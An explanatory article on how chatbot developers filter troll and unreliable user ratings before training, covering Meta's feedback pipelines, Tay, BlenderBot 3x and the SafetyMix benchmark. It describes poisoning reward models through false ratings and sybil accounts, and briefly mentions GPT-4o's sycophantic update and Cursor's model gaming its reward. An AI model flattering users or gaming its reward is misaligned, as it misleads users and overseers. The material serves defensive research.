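# Filtering malicious and unreliable users out of chatbot feedback

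## How user ratings reach a chatbot's training, and who gives bad ones

Developers of public chatbots ask users to rate answers, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and train later versions on some of those ratings. This supplements the older practice of paying trained annotators or crowdworkers (people who take small annotation jobs online) to judge answers by written guidelines. Ratings from organic users, the members of the public who use a system by choice, cost little and come from the people the product serves, but nobody has selected or instructed those users.

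Many users rate chatbot replies in good faith and mostly correctly. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) call them helpers in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. Trolls deliberately send abusive messages or give wrong feedback. Other users click without much thought. Filtering user feedback means deciding how much to trust each rating before a model learns from it.

### From a click to the next model

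*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how one kind of rating reaches training at Meta. Users of the company's assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold an answer and pick a heart, which happens for about 0.1% of messages. Meta logs the heart with the surrounding conversation and turns the record into a training example. Each example contains up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt, the answer, and a label, which is the judgement attached to the answer for training. The label is 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 otherwise. A missing heart therefore counts as a mildly negative rating, although most users who don't give one have expressed no opinion.

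Hearts are rare, so Han and colleagues raised their share to 10% in a training set of one million examples, about a hundred times their share of ordinary traffic. This gives more weight to every heart, including those given as a joke. They used this set to train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score answers. Their model estimates the probability that an answer will receive a heart.

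From this point, users are not involved until the next release. The chatbot writes four answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards the highest-scoring one. Two more reward models do the same for helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts. The helpfulness model had a weight of 0.7 and the safety model 0.3, while the heart model had 0.1 in one trial and 0.3 in another. Meta then tested the candidate versions on randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The version trained most heavily on hearts received 28% more of them, on about 0.128% of messages instead of 0.1%. A false rating does its damage indirectly, by slightly shifting the reward model, which then scores answers that the rater never saw.

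Some interfaces show two answers side by side and ask which is better. The record is then a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a note of which the rater preferred. A standard way to train a reward model on such pairs is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, use for Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

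σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses answer A is 50%, and if A leads by 2, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match the recorded choices. Suppose everyone prefers A, but a share q of raters report the opposite. A's lead then settles at ln((1 − q)/q), which falls from 4.6 when 1% of raters lie to 2.2 at 10%, 0.85 at 30% and zero at 50%. Above 50%, the other answer leads.

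Nie and colleagues take their preference pairs from trained annotators and rely less on organic users. Separate models predict what a user will do after an answer, such as give it a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes. The team found only those two predictions reliable enough to use, and used them to choose training examples through rejection sampling. This method generates several answers to a prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold, and trains the chatbot to imitate it.

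Developers usually process feedback in batches. They collect traffic, train a new version, test it and release it, so the chatbot does not learn from a rating immediately. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in just under a year. Meta deployed eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025 and ran a seven-day test on each. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, works much faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can release a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, using feedback inferred from what users do next. Even there, each cycle gathers billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interaction, and the company tests the new version before release. Jackson and colleagues say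 the signal is noisy enough to need large batches.

Bad raters are easier to spot when the cycle is longer. An account may leave dozens of ratings over a month, enough for a developer to notice a problem, but most accounts will leave only one or two over five hours.

### Bad messages and bad ratings

A user supplies a message and a rating, and either can be bad without the other. Someone who types an insult and then gives a thumbs-down to the chatbot's insulting reply has sent an abusive message but an accurate rating. Someone who politely asks about a medicine and then gives a thumbs-up to a dose they know is wrong has given a false rating, though the message was fine. A filter based on rudeness or profanity can therefore discard accurate ratings and keep false ones from polite users.

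Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied how users' messages relate to their feedback in two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They had no clicks to work with, so they used a language model to find user turns that praised or criticised the previous answer. They then scored the toxicity of three sets of 1,000 prompts from each collection: prompts that led to praise, prompts that led to criticism, and a random sample. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than those in the other two sets. When they read the conversations, they found users who praised the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused, and in LMSYS many of the praised exchanges were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules.

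The differences are small, and the automatic detector was right only about 55% of the time when sorting every turn of a conversation into praise, criticism or neither. Still, the examples show that "troll" is a poor description of some users who give bad feedback. A user who wanted forbidden content, got it and said thank you has truthfully reported their satisfaction, but the developer would still be wrong to train on that feedback.

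The distinction also limits what some of the best-known experiments can show. Ju and colleagues used data from BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot of 2022. Users in that data had supplied messages but no labels of their own, so the task was to find bad messages.

### Who gives bad ratings

Bad ratings come from people with quite different aims, and the aim affects what a developer can see in the data.

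| Motive | What the user does | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Gives poisoned ratings, meant to change what the model learns | Ratings that contradict most other people's, often on one topic; in organised groups, many accounts with similar choices and timing |
| Testing limits | Provokes the system to see what it will do | Difficult or offensive prompts, and praise for answers that break the rules |
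| Careless | Clicks to get past the button, or by accident | The same button every time, or clicks unrelated to the quality of the answer |
| Self-interested | Favours a product, company or view | Ordinary ratings elsewhere, with a steady tilt wherever the interest is at stake |
| Mistaken | Rates honestly but misjudges the answer | Errors that cluster on hard questions, where other honest users make them too |

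None of these traces proves a motive. A specialist who marks down a popular error contradicts the majority just as a malicious user does. A malicious user can also rate accurately for weeks and lie only on the subject they care about, leaving a record like that of a self-interested user or a helper with one odd opinion. Developers mostly have to work from the pattern of errors without knowing the motive.

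### Three patterns of error

If ten users each rate the same ten answers as good or bad, and ten of the hundred labels are wrong, those errors can be distributed across users and answers in very different ways.

Random errors happen when users press the wrong button. Each user makes about one error, and the probability of error, ε, is the same for every user and every answer. Taking a majority vote or collecting more data corrects nearly all of these errors.

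With content-dependent errors, the chance of a wrong rating is ε(x), which depends on the answer x. Nine of the ten answers are easy, and everyone rates them correctly. The tenth cites a nonexistent court case in fluent legal prose, and all ten users give it a thumbs-up. Voting can't correct this error because every user made it, and no individual user looks suspicious because their ratings are identical.

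When errors are user-dependent, the chance of a wrong label, ε(u), varies with the user u. For example, nine people might make no mistakes while a tenth reverses every label. Any one of the tenth person's labels might be an honest mistake, but a whole record of reversed labels is hard to explain that way, so a developer who can see all of one person's labels has much more evidence.

Real users mix these patterns. A person who presses thumbs-up on everything is wrong only when the answer is bad, so the error depends on both the user and the content. Ju and colleagues note that most research on learning from noisy labels deals with random or content-dependent errors and does not model individual annotators. In ordinary chatbot traffic, conversations are private and two users seldom rate the same answer. The ten-by-ten grid then has only one filled cell in each column, and the developer needs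 some other standard, such as a model's own prediction, to judge which labels are wrong.

### Remove, flip, weight or cap

A developer who suspects a rating can do one of four things with it, and a single formula shows how they relate. Training minimises a total error

L = Σ_u w_u Σ_i ℓ(x_ui, y_ui),

where ℓ measures how badly the model predicts label y on answer x, the inner sum runs over the ratings of one user, and w_u is the weight of that user. Ordinary training sets every w_u to 1.

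Removal takes terms out of the sum. In per-example filtering, the developer judges each rating on its own. In per-user filtering, the developer looks at everything a user has supplied and may drop all of it, which amounts to setting w_u to zero. Developers often decide what to remove using a trust score, a number that estimates how reliable a rating or a user is.

Flipping keeps the rating but reverses its label, so "good" becomes "bad". This recovers information from a user who consistently says the opposite of the truth, since their ratings are as informative as an honest user's, but not from one who clicks at random. Flipping also does more harm than removal when the filter flags a correct rating. If a filter flags 100 ratings and 60 of them are wrong, removal discards 40 correct labels, while flipping produces 60 correct labels and 40 new errors.

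A per-user weight, w_u, lets the developer trust a user's ratings partially instead of ignoring them or trusting them fully. This suits a user who is right three times out of four, because removing them would discard useful ratings and ordinary training would trust them too much. But the developer has to estimate the weight, and an attacker who learns how the developer does this can earn a high one.

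A per-user cap limits how many terms any account can add to the inner sum, whatever its trust score. If the cap is 20, an account with 5,000 ratings adds only 20 terms, whether its user is a liar or a helper. The developer doesn't have to judge who is honest, but one person or group can get around the cap by controlling many accounts, known as sybil accounts. With 20 ratings each, 500 of these accounts still contribute 10,000. Nie and colleagues apply a related cap at Meta, where no single chatbot character may supply more than 3% of the selected conversations, however popular it is. That cap is meant to balance the characters and doesn't restrict individual users.

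### Tay

Tay, the most famous chatbot that users turned bad, fits this scheme poorly. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, in the persona of a young American woman. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within a day Tay was posting racist messages.

Microsoft gave two explanations that week. A spokesperson first told eWeek, in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight for this attack.

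Lee's apology did not explain how the attack worked, as PCWorld pointed out at the time. Many people believed that users had typed "repeat after me" and that Tay both echoed the phrase that followed and added it to its vocabulary. Echoing a phrase would require no learning. Storing it for later use would be a kind of learning, but would not change the underlying model. Tay could also have been retrained on the day's conversations. Tay collapsed so quickly that the slow, batched route from rating to release is an unlikely explanation.

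Tay is therefore decent evidence that groups of users will organise to make a chatbot misbehave, and that its developer may fail to foresee how. It is weak evidence about poisoned ratings, because the users are known only to have sent messages, and nothing in Microsoft's account indicates that Tay learned from ratings.

### What developers disclose

Current policies are fairly clear that ratings can end up in training. OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if individual users rate an answer, the entire conversation may be used for training, even if they have opted out of training in general. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update because the model flattered its users. Its first post on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), lists thumbs ratings among the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models. A longer post a few days later confirmed that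 the update had added a new reward signal based on these ratings. That post describes OpenAI's tests and releases in some detail, but neither it nor the help page mentions any screening of the accounts behind the ratings.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that when a user clicks thumbs up or down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on the feedback. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. For commercial products, it also removes the link to the customer's ID. The consumer page does not mention whether Anthropic checks raters for reliability.

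Google comes closest to describing a check. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and accompanying help pages, updated in August 2026, say that specially trained teams review feedback and that the company uses it to develop machine-learning technologies. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. For Gemini Notebook, a research tool, Google's *What happens when you send feedback* specifies that feedback is disconnected from the account before reviewers see it. Reviewers may well spot an absurd rating this way, but the stated purpose of the review is to find problems that the feedback raises, and the Gemini Notebook page doesn't mention finding unreliable users.

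Meta's researchers have published more, and their accounts are mixed. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial" but apply no major filtering to it. They tried removing examples that taught the reward model to penalise proper refusals, but saw only marginal improvement, so they kept the adversarial examples and relied on the separate safety reward model. Nie and colleagues write that user signals remain noisy "despite extensive filtering", which is one reason they put annotators' preferences first. Their data selection has three phases, which remove private or unsafe material, thin out near-duplicate prompts and balance the remainder. As described, none of these phases scores the reliability of an account. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues discuss at length how the model learned to game its reward, but do not discuss users who might try to game it.

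The companies may screen ratings even though these documents don't mention it. A company that looks for coordinated raters has good reason not to publish its method, and privacy pages serve a different purpose. But the promise to cut the link between feedback and account could limit screening, because per-user filtering, weights and caps all require the developer to know which ratings came from the same person. A company could run those checks before it cuts the link, or replace the e-mail address with a random identifier that still ties one person's ratings together. Anthropic and Google don't say whether they do either. If a company does neither, its engineers can judge each rating only by itself, and a user who lies consistently but plausibly becomes very hard to find.

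## BlenderBot 3: what its public users did and how good their feedback was

Meta paid crowdworkers to check thousands of messages from BlenderBot 3 conversations, then released the conversations and ratings. Outsiders can therefore compare what users clicked with how the crowdworkers judged the same answers.

### The deployment

BlenderBot 3 opened to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022, on a public web page. It ran on a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), could search the internet, and kept notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Users could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each of its messages. According to Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users who clicked thumbs-down could then mark the message as off-topic, nonsensical, rude, spam-like or other. Users could also type a comment. A safety classifier,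 a model that predicts whether a message is offensive, checked each reply, and the system replaced those it flagged with a stock change of subject.

Users had to accept that the bot was for research and entertainment and might make untrue or offensive statements, and they had to promise not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. The terms allowed Meta to release selected conversations for research, but users could withhold any conversation with a checkbox. Before crowdworkers or researchers saw the remaining conversations, Meta removed identifying details. The withheld conversations are missing from the released data and may have differed in character from the shared ones.

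Screenshots of bad answers spread within days of BlenderBot 3's release. Information Age (2022) reported that the bot had called Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "too creepy and manipulative", claimed that Donald Trump was still president, and produced antisemitic stereotypes. The magazine also mentioned Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. Malicious ratings cannot explain BlenderBot 3's answers, because Meta still described training on the public's conversations as a future step.

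Joelle Pineau, who managed fundamental AI research at Meta, called some of the answers "painful" to see and published early figures on 8 August. Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, and 25% of participants had given feedback. Users had flagged 0.11% of the 260,000 bot messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. Most messages received no rating, so the share of bad answers could be much higher.

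One reason users gave so little feedback may be that rating gets in the way of chatting. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) watched 40 paid participants use the same chatbot and interviewed them afterwards. On average, participants rated their willingness to help AI research by giving feedback at 4.0 out of 5. But rating a message meant breaking off the conversation to think about something else, and one participant said they wouldn't evaluate the chat until it was over.

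### Adversarial conversations and adversarial people

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations that users had shared between launch and 17 November 2022. They called a conversation adversarial if the deployed safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. They classed 60,128 conversations (26%) as adversarial, and these contained 29% of all human messages.

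In their paper and on the web page that accompanies the data, Xu and colleagues write that about 30% of participants held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. But their rule sorts conversations rather than people, so someone who held one abusive conversation and four ordinary ones appears in both groups. Without a count of the users in each group, readers can't work out from the paper what share of participants were adversarial.

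The share of conversations classed as adversarial also depends heavily on the threshold. It rises from 26% to 42% if the limit is lowered from 5% of messages to 2%, and to 47% if it is lowered to 1%. An average conversation had about 23 messages. Under the 5% rule, a single flag makes any conversation of fewer than 20 messages adversarial, and under the 1% rule it does the same for any conversation of fewer than 100. Xu and colleagues call the split "relatively arbitrary".

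The classifier also made many mistakes. On messages from this deployment it scored 51 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of unsafe messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are right. A version that Meta retrained on deployment data scored 98. This comparison understates the older classifier's accuracy, because it had already screened the bot's replies and the unsafe ones left in the data were those it had missed. Even so, some of the "adversarial" conversations probably came from people who had only raised a sensitive subject, and some abusive users will have been counted as standard.

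The quality of people's messages nevertheless differed greatly between the two groups. Xu and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to judge each of about 13,000 messages as good or bad, and took the majority view. The crowdworkers rated 75% of human messages as good in standard conversations and 46% in adversarial ones. For the bot's messages, the figures were 86% and 77%, which are closer together and higher than its users' in both groups.

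In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers judged 23% of human messages inappropriate and another 31% or so bad for other reasons, most often for ignoring what the bot had just written. The bot's messages were inappropriate 2.4% of the time in these conversations, compared with 0.6% in standard ones. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the bot's unsafe messages to users who provoked it or were toxic themselves.

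Publicity probably drew some of those users. After the launch, many conversations were about divisive politics, or about Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. A small group of users whom Meta had found through advertisements before the launch had far fewer adversarial conversations and set off the safety classifier less often. Xu and colleagues also say that most players behaved well in LIGHT, their earlier chatbot game, which scored people on how well they played a character. The 26% figure comes from a chatbot that was in the news and that Meta invited people to test, so it is a poor estimate for other products.

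### How often the ratings were right

Users rated roughly 4% of the bot's messages, with about as many likes as dislikes. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge a sample of the responses that received each kind of rating, except "inappropriate", for which the crowdworkers judged all 2,272. The table gives the percentage of responses that crowdworkers called good.

| User's rating | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
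|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 84.8 | 76.6 |
| Liked | 89.7 | 91.7 | 80.9 |
| Disliked: off-topic | 38.4 | 38.8 | 35.6 |
| Disliked: inappropriate | 45.8 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| Disliked: nonsensical | 53.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Disliked: other | 70.5 | 71.1 | 65.9 |

The ratings were informative, since crowdworkers approved of liked responses more often than unrated ones, and of disliked responses much less often. But they also approved of 45.8% of the responses that users had flagged as inappropriate. Trolls reporting harmless answers for fun might produce a figure like this.

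Most of the disagreement must have a source other than trolls, however, because the figure is still 44.0% in standard conversations, where users seldom wrote anything offensive. Users may have had stricter standards than the crowdworkers, or chosen the wrong reason from the menu. The two groups may not have fully agreed on the remaining 54% either, because a crowdworker could call a response bad for being nonsensical rather than inappropriate.

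Missing reports were a bigger problem than false ones. Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, which would be about 30,000 of the 2.76 million in the data if their sample was representative. Users flagged 2,272 messages, and crowdworkers disputed about 1,040 of those flags. By that estimate, tens of thousands of inappropriate messages went unreported, and filtering users cannot recover those missing reports.

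### Did trolls corrupt the ratings?

People in adversarial conversations gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 3.1% of the bot's messages, compared with 5.0% in standard conversations, even though trolls would have needed to rate often and wrongly to mislead Meta. About a fifth of all ratings came from adversarial conversations.

Users' dislikes were not obviously less reliable in adversarial conversations than in standard ones. Crowdworkers agreed that the response was bad for about 55% of dislikes in adversarial conversations and 50% in standard ones, when each reason for a dislike is weighted by how often users chose it. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback was genuine even when the conversation was toxic.

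The raw percentages make these users look slightly more reliable than they were. The bot gave more bad responses in adversarial conversations, so a person who clicked thumbs-down at random would have been right more often there. An odds ratio adjusts for this. The odds that a response is good are the number of good responses for each bad one. Dividing the odds for liked responses by the odds for unrated ones measures how informative a like is. A ratio of 1 would mean that liked responses were no more likely to be good than unrated ones.

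Standard: (91.7 / 8.3) ÷ (84.8 / 15.2) ≈ 11.0 ÷ 5.6 ≈ 2.0

Adversarial: (80.9 / 19.1) ÷ (76.6 / 23.4) ≈ 4.2 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 1.3

A like doubled the odds that a response was good in a standard conversation but raised them by less than a third in an adversarial one. A liked response from an adversarial conversation was less likely to be good than an unrated response from a standard one (80.9% against 84.8%). A dislike multiplied the odds that a response was bad by about 5.7 in standard conversations and 4.0 in adversarial ones, so dislikes were less informative in adversarial conversations but still far more informative than likes.

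The published averages imply that crowdworkers judged only about 550 liked responses from adversarial conversations, so the true ratio could plausibly lie between 1.0 and 1.65. The fall from 2.0 is still unlikely to be chance. As the threshold for "adversarial" loosens from 5% to 2% and then 1%, more ordinary conversations enter the group and, as expected, its ratio rises from 1.3 to 1.5 and then 1.7. The ratio for standard conversations stays at about 2.0 at all three thresholds.

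It is much harder to tell how many of the likes came from trolls. If honest likes were as informative in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, crowdworkers would have called about 87% of liked responses good instead of 81%. Trolls who liked only bad responses could cause that drop by giving 7% of the likes, while people who clicked at random would need to have given 57%. A mixture of the two groups would also fit the data.

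It also fits users like those Liu and colleagues found, who sincerely praise a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Crowdworkers would reject those likes too.

### Crowdworkers as a standard

All these figures depend on treating the crowdworkers' majority verdict as correct, but the crowdworkers were reading someone else's conversation. The user knew what they had wanted to find out, whether the bot had understood them, and whether what it said about their life was true. A crowdworker might approve of a fluent recommendation for a restaurant that the user knew had closed. But crowdworkers had no stake in the conversation and had passed a short test of the task, so they were better placed to recognise a rating given as a joke.

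Xu and colleagues take the high rate of disagreement over every kind of dislike as a sign of how difficult it is to judge conversation. Random mistakes by crowdworkers would make users look less accurate than they were and push the odds ratios towards 1. If crowdworkers found adversarial conversations harder to judge because of the sarcasm and baiting, their mistakes would explain part of the fall from 2.0 to 1.3.

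### How Meta handled the noise

When it launched the chatbot, Meta AI announced learning methods that "either filter or down-weight feedback that looks suspicious". It reported that the best approach was to learn how much to trust each user from their whole behaviour across conversations. This claim was based on troll-detection experiments by Ju and colleagues. The follow-up project, which produced BlenderBot 3x, was a chance to apply this approach to real ratings.

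Xu and colleagues tried the strictest form of per-user filtering once and measured its effect. They first trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. For the filtered version, they used a rule from Ju and colleagues. They split the ratings into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to predict the ratings in the part left out. If a user's ratings disagreed with the predictions too often, they removed everything that user had rated.

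The filter raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0% on messages where all three crowdworkers agreed. If these messages came from the 8% of crowdworker judgements that the team had set aside for testing, there were at most about 1,800 of them, so the net gain was at most about two dozen correct judgements. Xu and colleagues do not report what rate of disagreement led to removal or how many users the filter removed.

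The small gain is not surprising, because the filter had few ratings to work with. Only 19% of conversations contained any ratings, and those averaged about two and a half each. For a person with two ratings, one honest disagreement with the model means a 50% disagreement rate. Users who came back many times gave the filter more evidence, but the paper does not report results by how many ratings each person gave.

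Paying crowdworkers for better labels helped much more. A reward model trained on their judgements alone reached 88.8%. In a separate series of runs, a model trained on 1,931 crowdworker judgements scored 82.5%, while one trained on about 80,000 ratings from organic users scored 80.7%. Adding the organic ratings to a small set of crowdworker judgements improved the model by about a point, and adding them to the full set made almost no difference. These comparisons favour the crowdworkers because they also supplied the test answers, so a model trained on their judgements can score better partly by learning their tastes.

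The reward model that Xu and colleagues later used combined crowdworker judgements, organic feedback and existing safety datasets. They describe the organic feedback in some reward models as "denoised", but not in this one, so it is unclear whether it included the filtered ratings.

#### Relabelling every response

Xu and colleagues then used the reward model to label every response in the data as good or bad. They trained the chatbot on these labels instead of the users' ratings, which covered only 4% of responses. The labels could correct false ratings but, as the researchers acknowledge, could also replace correct ratings with wrong ones.

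The researchers compared the options on a smaller chatbot with 3 billion parameters, using the reward model to estimate what share of its new responses were good. The original chatbot scored 83.3%. Training it directly on users' ratings, together with some public dialogue data, raised this to 85.1%. The score was 89.5% when a reward model trained only on organic ratings labelled all the responses, and 90.4% when the reward model had also learned from crowdworkers. Most of the improvement therefore came from extending the users' judgements to the whole dataset.

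These scores are partly circular, because the reward model that chose the labels also scored the results. A second measure, which counted the words a response shared with one written by an expert, gives some independent support. It fell when the team used raw ratings and rose when they used relabelled data.

#### The Cringe loss

A chatbot can learn from a good response by imitating it, but learning from a bad one requires a different method. Meta first planned to add a classifier that would reject poor wording as the chatbot wrote. For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues switched to the Cringe loss, a training method that Adolphs, Gao and colleagues introduced in *The CRINGE Loss* (2022), a few months after BlenderBot 3 launched.

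Language models write one token at a time, giving every possible next token a score and favouring those with high scores. For each token in a bad response, the method draws an alternative from the handful that the model currently rates highest, leaving out the bad token itself. If s⁻ is the score of the bad token and s⁺ that of the alternative, the penalty is

log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)).

The penalty is about 2.1 when the bad token leads by 2, 0.7 when the scores are level, and 0.1 when the bad token trails by 2. Training reduces the penalty by pushing the bad token down and the alternative up. This is the Bradley–Terry formula from the training of reward models, applied to a pair of tokens instead of a pair of answers. The total error adds this penalty, multiplied by an adjustable weight α, to the ordinary error on good responses:

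L = L_good + α L_bad.

The model then generates new responses, the reward model labels them, and training begins again on the enlarged dataset. Adolphs and colleagues found that even two rounds could improve the model significantly.

The loss does not check whether the labels are correct. If a troll gave a good response a thumbs-down and that label reached the loss unaltered, training would steer the chatbot away from every token of the response and towards alternatives that nobody had approved.

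#### The filter in the final model

For the full 175-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues added a different user filter. They labelled the responses with the reward model and an updated safety classifier, then discarded thumbs-up examples from users who had produced unsafe examples during their conversations, but kept the thumbs-down examples. They describe this as following Ju and colleagues. The filter on the reward model's data removed users whose ratings looked wrong, whereas this one depended on whether users' conversations contained unsafe material, however accurately they rated.

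Keeping the negative examples makes sense because, in adversarial conversations, crowdworkers agreed with users' dislikes much more often than with their likes. That evidence applies only loosely, since by this stage most labels came from the reward model rather than users' clicks. The final method was also cruder than the 2022 plan. It either kept a user's positive examples or removed them all, and it did not use trust scores to weight each user's feedback.

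### What BlenderBot 3x gained

Crowdworkers called 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's responses good. For BlenderBot 3x, the share was 88.7% after one round of training, 90.9% after two, and 94.4% after three. Meta also put the new model on its public site, where organic users liked 3.47% of its messages and disliked 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for the old model.

The improvement is large, and two groups of judges agree on its direction, but it does not show that filtering users works. Besides the filter, the new model had relabelled data, the Cringe loss, crowdworkers' judgements, corrected capitalisation and extra rules against repetition and missing punctuation. Xu and colleagues did not train a version without the filter, so the filter could account for any share of the nine points, including none. The crowdworkers' comparison also used 213 conversations whose contexts were safe, which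 leaves out the kind in which trolls should have done the most damage.

The project's only direct measurement of user filtering is the 1.3-point improvement in the reward model. This is mild evidence for the method, from a setting where most people left few ratings and a modest budget for crowdworkers produced a much larger improvement.

Discarding abusive users also removes messages that a chatbot needs to learn how to answer them. In the experiments with the smaller chatbot, relabelling alone did not make it safer. In the most hostile conversations, 59.8% of its replies were safe, compared with 64.2% for the original. Xu and colleagues then trained it to change the subject after unsafe messages from the deployment, but not in safe conversations, and the share of safe replies rose to 99.6%.

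Meta released the data with a filter for other researchers called FilterOutAdversarialHumans. It keeps only examples from conversations in which, as Xu and colleagues put it, "the human never triggered the safety classifier". The filter removes conversations rather than users, so if someone was abusive in one conversation and civil in another, it keeps the civil one. It uses the classifier that annotated the released data, not the one that ran on the live site. A single flag puts all but very long conversations over the 1% threshold, so that threshold gives a rough idea of how much feedback such a rule discards. Conversations over the threshold contained about half of all the ratings, and crowdworkers agreed with the dislikes in them slightly more often than with those in the rest.

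## SafetyMix: judging each message or judging the user

Both user filters in the BlenderBot 3x project followed methods that Ju and colleagues published on 5 August 2022, the day BlenderBot 3 opened to the public. Ju and colleagues asked whether a developer should judge each labelled message separately or also consider what else the same user supplied. Real chat logs can't easily settle this, because the developer doesn't know which users were lying. They therefore built SafetyMix, a benchmark that combines real messages with simulated users, so that they know who lies and how.

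In SafetyMix, a classifier learns to sort messages into safe and unsafe from 200 training examples. These come from about 20 simulated users, who each supply and label about ten messages. In the main experiments, half of the users are trolls, meaning that they give wrong labels. Some trolls also send offensive messages that classifiers struggle to recognise. The benchmark's main result is the error rate, the share of test messages that the trained classifier sorts wrongly.

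### The messages and the users

The messages come from *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), in which Dinan, Humeau and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write things that would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. Some crowdworkers only had to write offensive messages, which SafetyMix calls standard. Others had to write offensive messages that an existing classifier would mistake for safe ones, which SafetyMix calls adversarial, and earned a game point each time they succeeded. The safe messages came from small talk between pairs of people getting to know each other. On the SafetyMix project page, Ju and colleagues describe a pool of 30,000 messages, half standard and half adversarial, of which 10% are unsafe.

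Adversarial messages are much harder to classify than standard ones. Swearing appeared in 18.2% of the standard offensive messages, but in 2.6% or less of the adversarial ones in each round of collection. Writers of adversarial messages relied more on negation, figures of speech and background knowledge, such as knowing that many cultures find eating cats offensive. One classifier that Dinan and colleagues trained on standard messages and older Wikipedia comments had an F1 score of 88.0 out of 100 on standard messages and 41.8 on adversarial ones. All the SafetyMix filters use a classifier to find false labels, so they have the same weakness.

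A two-by-two matrix describes how a simulated user labels messages. The rows give the true nature of a message, the columns give the user's label, and each entry is a probability:

| | User labels it safe | User labels it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Message is safe | a | 1 − a |
| Message is unsafe | 1 − b | b |

A helper has a = 1 and b = 1. The six troll types differ in these two numbers and in the messages they send. In the next table, p is the share of labels that a troll reverses or chooses at random. Researchers can adjust p in the benchmark's code. The lazy troll's values assume that a random choice is equally likely to be either label.

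| User | Messages | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Standard | 1 | 1 |
| Troll | Standard | 1 − p | 1 − p |
| Master troll | Adversarial | 1 − p | 1 − p |
| Lazy troll | Standard | 1 − p/2 | 1 − p/2 |
| Safe troll | Standard and adversarial | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe troll | Standard and adversarial | 0 | 1 |
| Gaslight troll | Adversarial, unsafe only | (sends no safe messages) | 0 |

The lazy troll is really a careless user, since nothing in the simulation requires intent to mislead. The safe troll and the unsafe troll each give every message the same label, so their labels contain no information about the message, and flipping the labels cannot recover any.

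The matrix also shows why counting a user's mistakes can mislead. Suppose each user has ten messages, nine safe and one unsafe, the same proportions as the pool. An unsafe troll then makes nine mistakes and is easy to spot, while a safe troll makes only one, which looks like an honest slip. But if ten of 20 users were safe trolls, they would mislabel half the unsafe messages in the training set.

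### Checking labels by cross-validation

The filters must identify doubtful labels without knowing the right answers, so Ju and colleagues use cross-validation. They split the training set into three parts and score the messages in each part with a classifier trained on the other two, so the classifier has not learned from the labels of the messages it scores. Xu and colleagues later applied cross-validation to real ratings.

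A label's trust score can then be the probability the classifier assigns to that label. For example, if the classifier gives a message a 40% chance of being safe, a user's "safe" label scores 0.4 and an "unsafe" label would score 0.6.

A classifier trained partly on false labels can still detect them when honest labels form a consistent majority. If half the users are trolls who reverse 80% of their labels and the other half are honest helpers, 40% of all labels are false. That leaves 60% of the labels on any type of message correct, so a classifier that learns the most common label for each type will tend to disagree with the trolls. If the trolls reversed every label, half of all labels would be false, and the classifier could not tell which half from the labels alone. If such trolls were the majority, the classifier would learn their false labels and tend to disagree with the helpers.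 The classifier also has some knowledge from outside SafetyMix, because its developers first trained it on Reddit discussions.

A dataset this small leaves little margin for error. Each of the three checking classifiers learns from about 133 labels, and if the split spreads a troll's messages across the parts, each classifier also learns from some of that troll's other false labels.

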